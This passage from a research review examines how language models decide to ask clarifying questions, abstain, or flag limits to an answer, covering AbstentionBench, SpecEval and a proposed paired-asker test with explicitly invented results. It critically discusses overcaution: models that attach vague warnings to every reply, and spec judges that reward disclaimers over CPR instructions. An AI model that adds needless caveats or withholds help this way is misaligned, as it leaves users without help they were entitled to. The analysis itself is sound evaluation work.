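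The questions themselves improved more clearly. Human annotators judged that 50% of the model's questions would resolve the ambiguity before training and 88% after. On the second dataset, the share of correct final answers rose from 8% to 35%, and a perfect controller would have raised it only to 42%. GPT-4o played the user and graded the answers, so results could differ in real conversations.

One of the rewards for a clarifying question would be risky to reuse elsewhere, because it can penalise questions worth asking. It adds 0.5 if the user's reply changes the final answer and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. Suppose an assistant asks which day a visitor is travelling, and the answer changes only for the 15% who are travelling on Sunday. The average reward for asking would be 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.85 × 0.3 = −0.18. The average is negative unless at least 37.5% of replies change the answer, whereas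 by the cost rule, asking was the best choice whenever more than 6.7% of visitors were travelling on a Sunday.

This does no harm in Cao and colleagues' system, where the reward only helps to choose between questions. But a developer who used the reward to decide whether to ask at all would train a model to skip useful questions that usually confirm the obvious answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for the information gained from a question, which might avoid this problem if it also credits replies that confirm an answer.

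*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) shows how bad an untrained model can be at deciding when to ask a question. The model had to work out what a speaker was referring to. It asked a question in 52% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 74% of those that did. Its accuracy was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.2% it got when it never asked.

Some cases in this study needed two or three questions. The table shows how often each method asked the right number and then answered correctly.

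| Method | Two questions needed | Three questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| Training on examples | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| The study's own method | 85.3% | 56.2% |

In one run, the model trained with GRPO stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. So a reward for good outcomes may teach a model to ask a question without teaching it to keep asking until it has enough information. When an answer has several limits, the model could settle one condition and guess the rest.

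### What AbstentionBench counts as abstention

A developer who tries any of these methods needs a test to see whether it worked. The broadest one for unanswerable questions comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, who combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. They sorted the questions into six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer;
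- the question has a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?";
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background lacks a necessary detail, such as a patient's history;
- the user's meaning is unclear, as when a question doesn't say which country it is about.

Four of these involve kinds of limits already discussed (date, framing, missing facts and unclear meaning). The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

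Reasoning training made recall worse. The table compares two reasoning models with the models that their developers started from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, trained from it | 80% | 43% |

The paper reports an average fall of 24%, which these figures show is in percentage points. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, with recall of 66% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 68% for one 50 times its size.

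Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong rewards make reasoning models abstain less. Their most direct evidence is fairly weak. They tested Tülu 3, an open series of models, before and after a stage of training with such rewards, and average recall fell from 67% to 66% in the large version and from 53% to 51% in the small one. Reasoning models also don't all abstain less, since OpenAI's o1 scored 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

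All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 tests by Gu and colleagues, two other reasoning models also tended to detect a gap and answer anyway.

AbstentionBench defines abstention so broadly that it is hard to tell from a model's recall how well it states the limits of its answers. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model could ask for the weight, work out doses for several weights, or reply "I can't say". Under the judge model's instructions, all three kinds of response count as abstentions. Two models with equal recall could therefore differ greatly in how much they help the user.

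The judge also doesn't check whether a model identifies the right missing fact. A warning that doses vary by breed could count as an abstention even if it never mentioned weight. The judge's input includes a label giving the desired behaviour for each question, which could bias its verdicts, though they matched human labels 88% of the time.

### Whether models follow their published norms

Another way to test a model is to compare what it does with what its developer says it should do. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers this way. A language model wrote 20 test prompts for each of 118 statements from guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Judge models then decided whether each reply followed the statement.

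The main result uses each developer's own model to judge its replies. Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's guidelines in 82% of cases, OpenAI's followed OpenAI's in 76%, and Google's followed Google's in 64%. These percentages aren't a fair ranking of the companies, because each company's guidelines set a different standard. They also don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use, since the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad behaviour. They average over many topics, so a model could score 80% overall and still rarely follow a rule about uncertainty or clarifying questions.

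The judges can also apply a rule too literally. Under OpenAI's guidelines at the time, the assistant was supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. The judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule. A developer who used such scores as a reward would train a model to give disclaimers instead of help.

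Different judges also disagree with each other. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check the same 5,000 replies against OpenAI's guidelines. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42). In one disputed case, o3 flagged an educational reply because it had no disclaimer about financial advice. A test of scope signals has to determine whether a reply needs a caveat, so that decision shouldn't depend on a judge's general impression.

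### A test with paired askers

A more direct test would put the same question to a model twice, from one asker inside the answer's domain of validity and one outside it. The test writers would record the limit in advance, so the judge would have something definite to check. For the bus, one visitor mentions an appointment on Tuesday and the other mentions seeing an aunt on Sunday. The test would score four things:

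1. **Flagged when needed.** The reply to the Sunday visitor states a limit or asks about the day.
2. **Left out when not needed.** The reply to the Tuesday visitor does neither.
3. **Named correctly.** The reply mentions Sundays, and not just that "services may vary".
4. **Acted on.** People who play the Sunday visitor, and see only the reply, don't wait for the 12.

A reply that is simply right for the Sunday visitor, such as "Take the 14", should also pass. So should a reply general enough to be right for both visitors, which is the kind of reply granularity fine-tuning is meant to produce.

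Here are invented results for two models on 100 such pairs. One adds a warning to every reply, often a vague one, and the other warns only selectively.

| | Flags everything | Flags selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 100 askers outside the domain | 100 | 80 |
| Flagged, of 100 askers inside the domain | 100 | 10 |
| Right limit named, of 100 askers outside | 40 | 72 |
| Avoided the mistake, of 100 askers outside | 20 | 54 |
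| Wrongly put off, of 100 askers inside | 5 | 1 |

The model that flags everything would score higher on recall alone, by 100% to 80%. But only half of its warnings go to people who need one, compared with 80 of the selective model's 90 warnings.

Scoring each pair as a whole makes the difference clearer. Say a model passes a pair if it names the right limit for the asker outside and adds no limit for the asker inside. The model that flags everything would fail all 100 pairs, as would a model that never flags anything. The selective model names the right limit in 72 pairs, and at most 10 of those can fail because of a needless warning, so it passes between 62 and 72. With 100 pairs, a pass rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the test could easily separate the selective model from the one that flags everything, but it could not separate two selective models that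 score 65% and 60%.

The pair score shouldn't be the only measure, because it gives both askers equal weight. Suppose, as before, that a visitor loses 100 units by waiting for a bus that never comes, 1 by reading a warning and 20 by being wrongly put off. If 15% of real visitors travel on Sunday, the average loss is 15 units with no warnings, 13.9 with the model that flags everything and 7.3 with the selective one.

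Suppose instead that the first model always named the right limit, and that 75% of Sunday visitors heeded it even though every reply had a warning. Its average loss would be 5.6 units, lower than the selective model's, although it would still pass no pairs. If only 1% of visitors travelled on Sunday, the selective model would again have the lower average loss, at 0.8 units compared with 2.2. Developers should therefore report the scores for the two askers separately and weight them by each asker's share of the product's users.

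The test writers would also miss some limits. If a model warns a visitor in a wheelchair about the older buses, but the answer key mentions only Sundays, the judge should set the reply aside for a person to check. Otherwise the judge could count a sensible reply as an error, as the raters did in the study that deleted names from questions. Checking the grammar for the three markers of widened summaries wouldn't be enough either, since "The 12 ran to the hospital" is in the past tense but still doesn't mention Sundays.

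Existing benchmarks already cover parts of this test. AbstentionBench's mathematics and science sets pair each incomplete question with a complete version, so they can show whether a model flags missing information and whether it answers when nothing is missing. Cao and colleagues' questions are similarly paired and come with human-checked clarifying questions, which a judge could use to check whether a model named the right missing fact. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured how people responded to a reply, but only whether they accepted it as true.

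A developer could build many of the pairs by supplying a missing fact as a detail about the asker. In the question about driving in the left lane, one driver could mention being in Leeds and the other in Lyon. The fourth score would take more work because people would have to read the replies and decide what to do.
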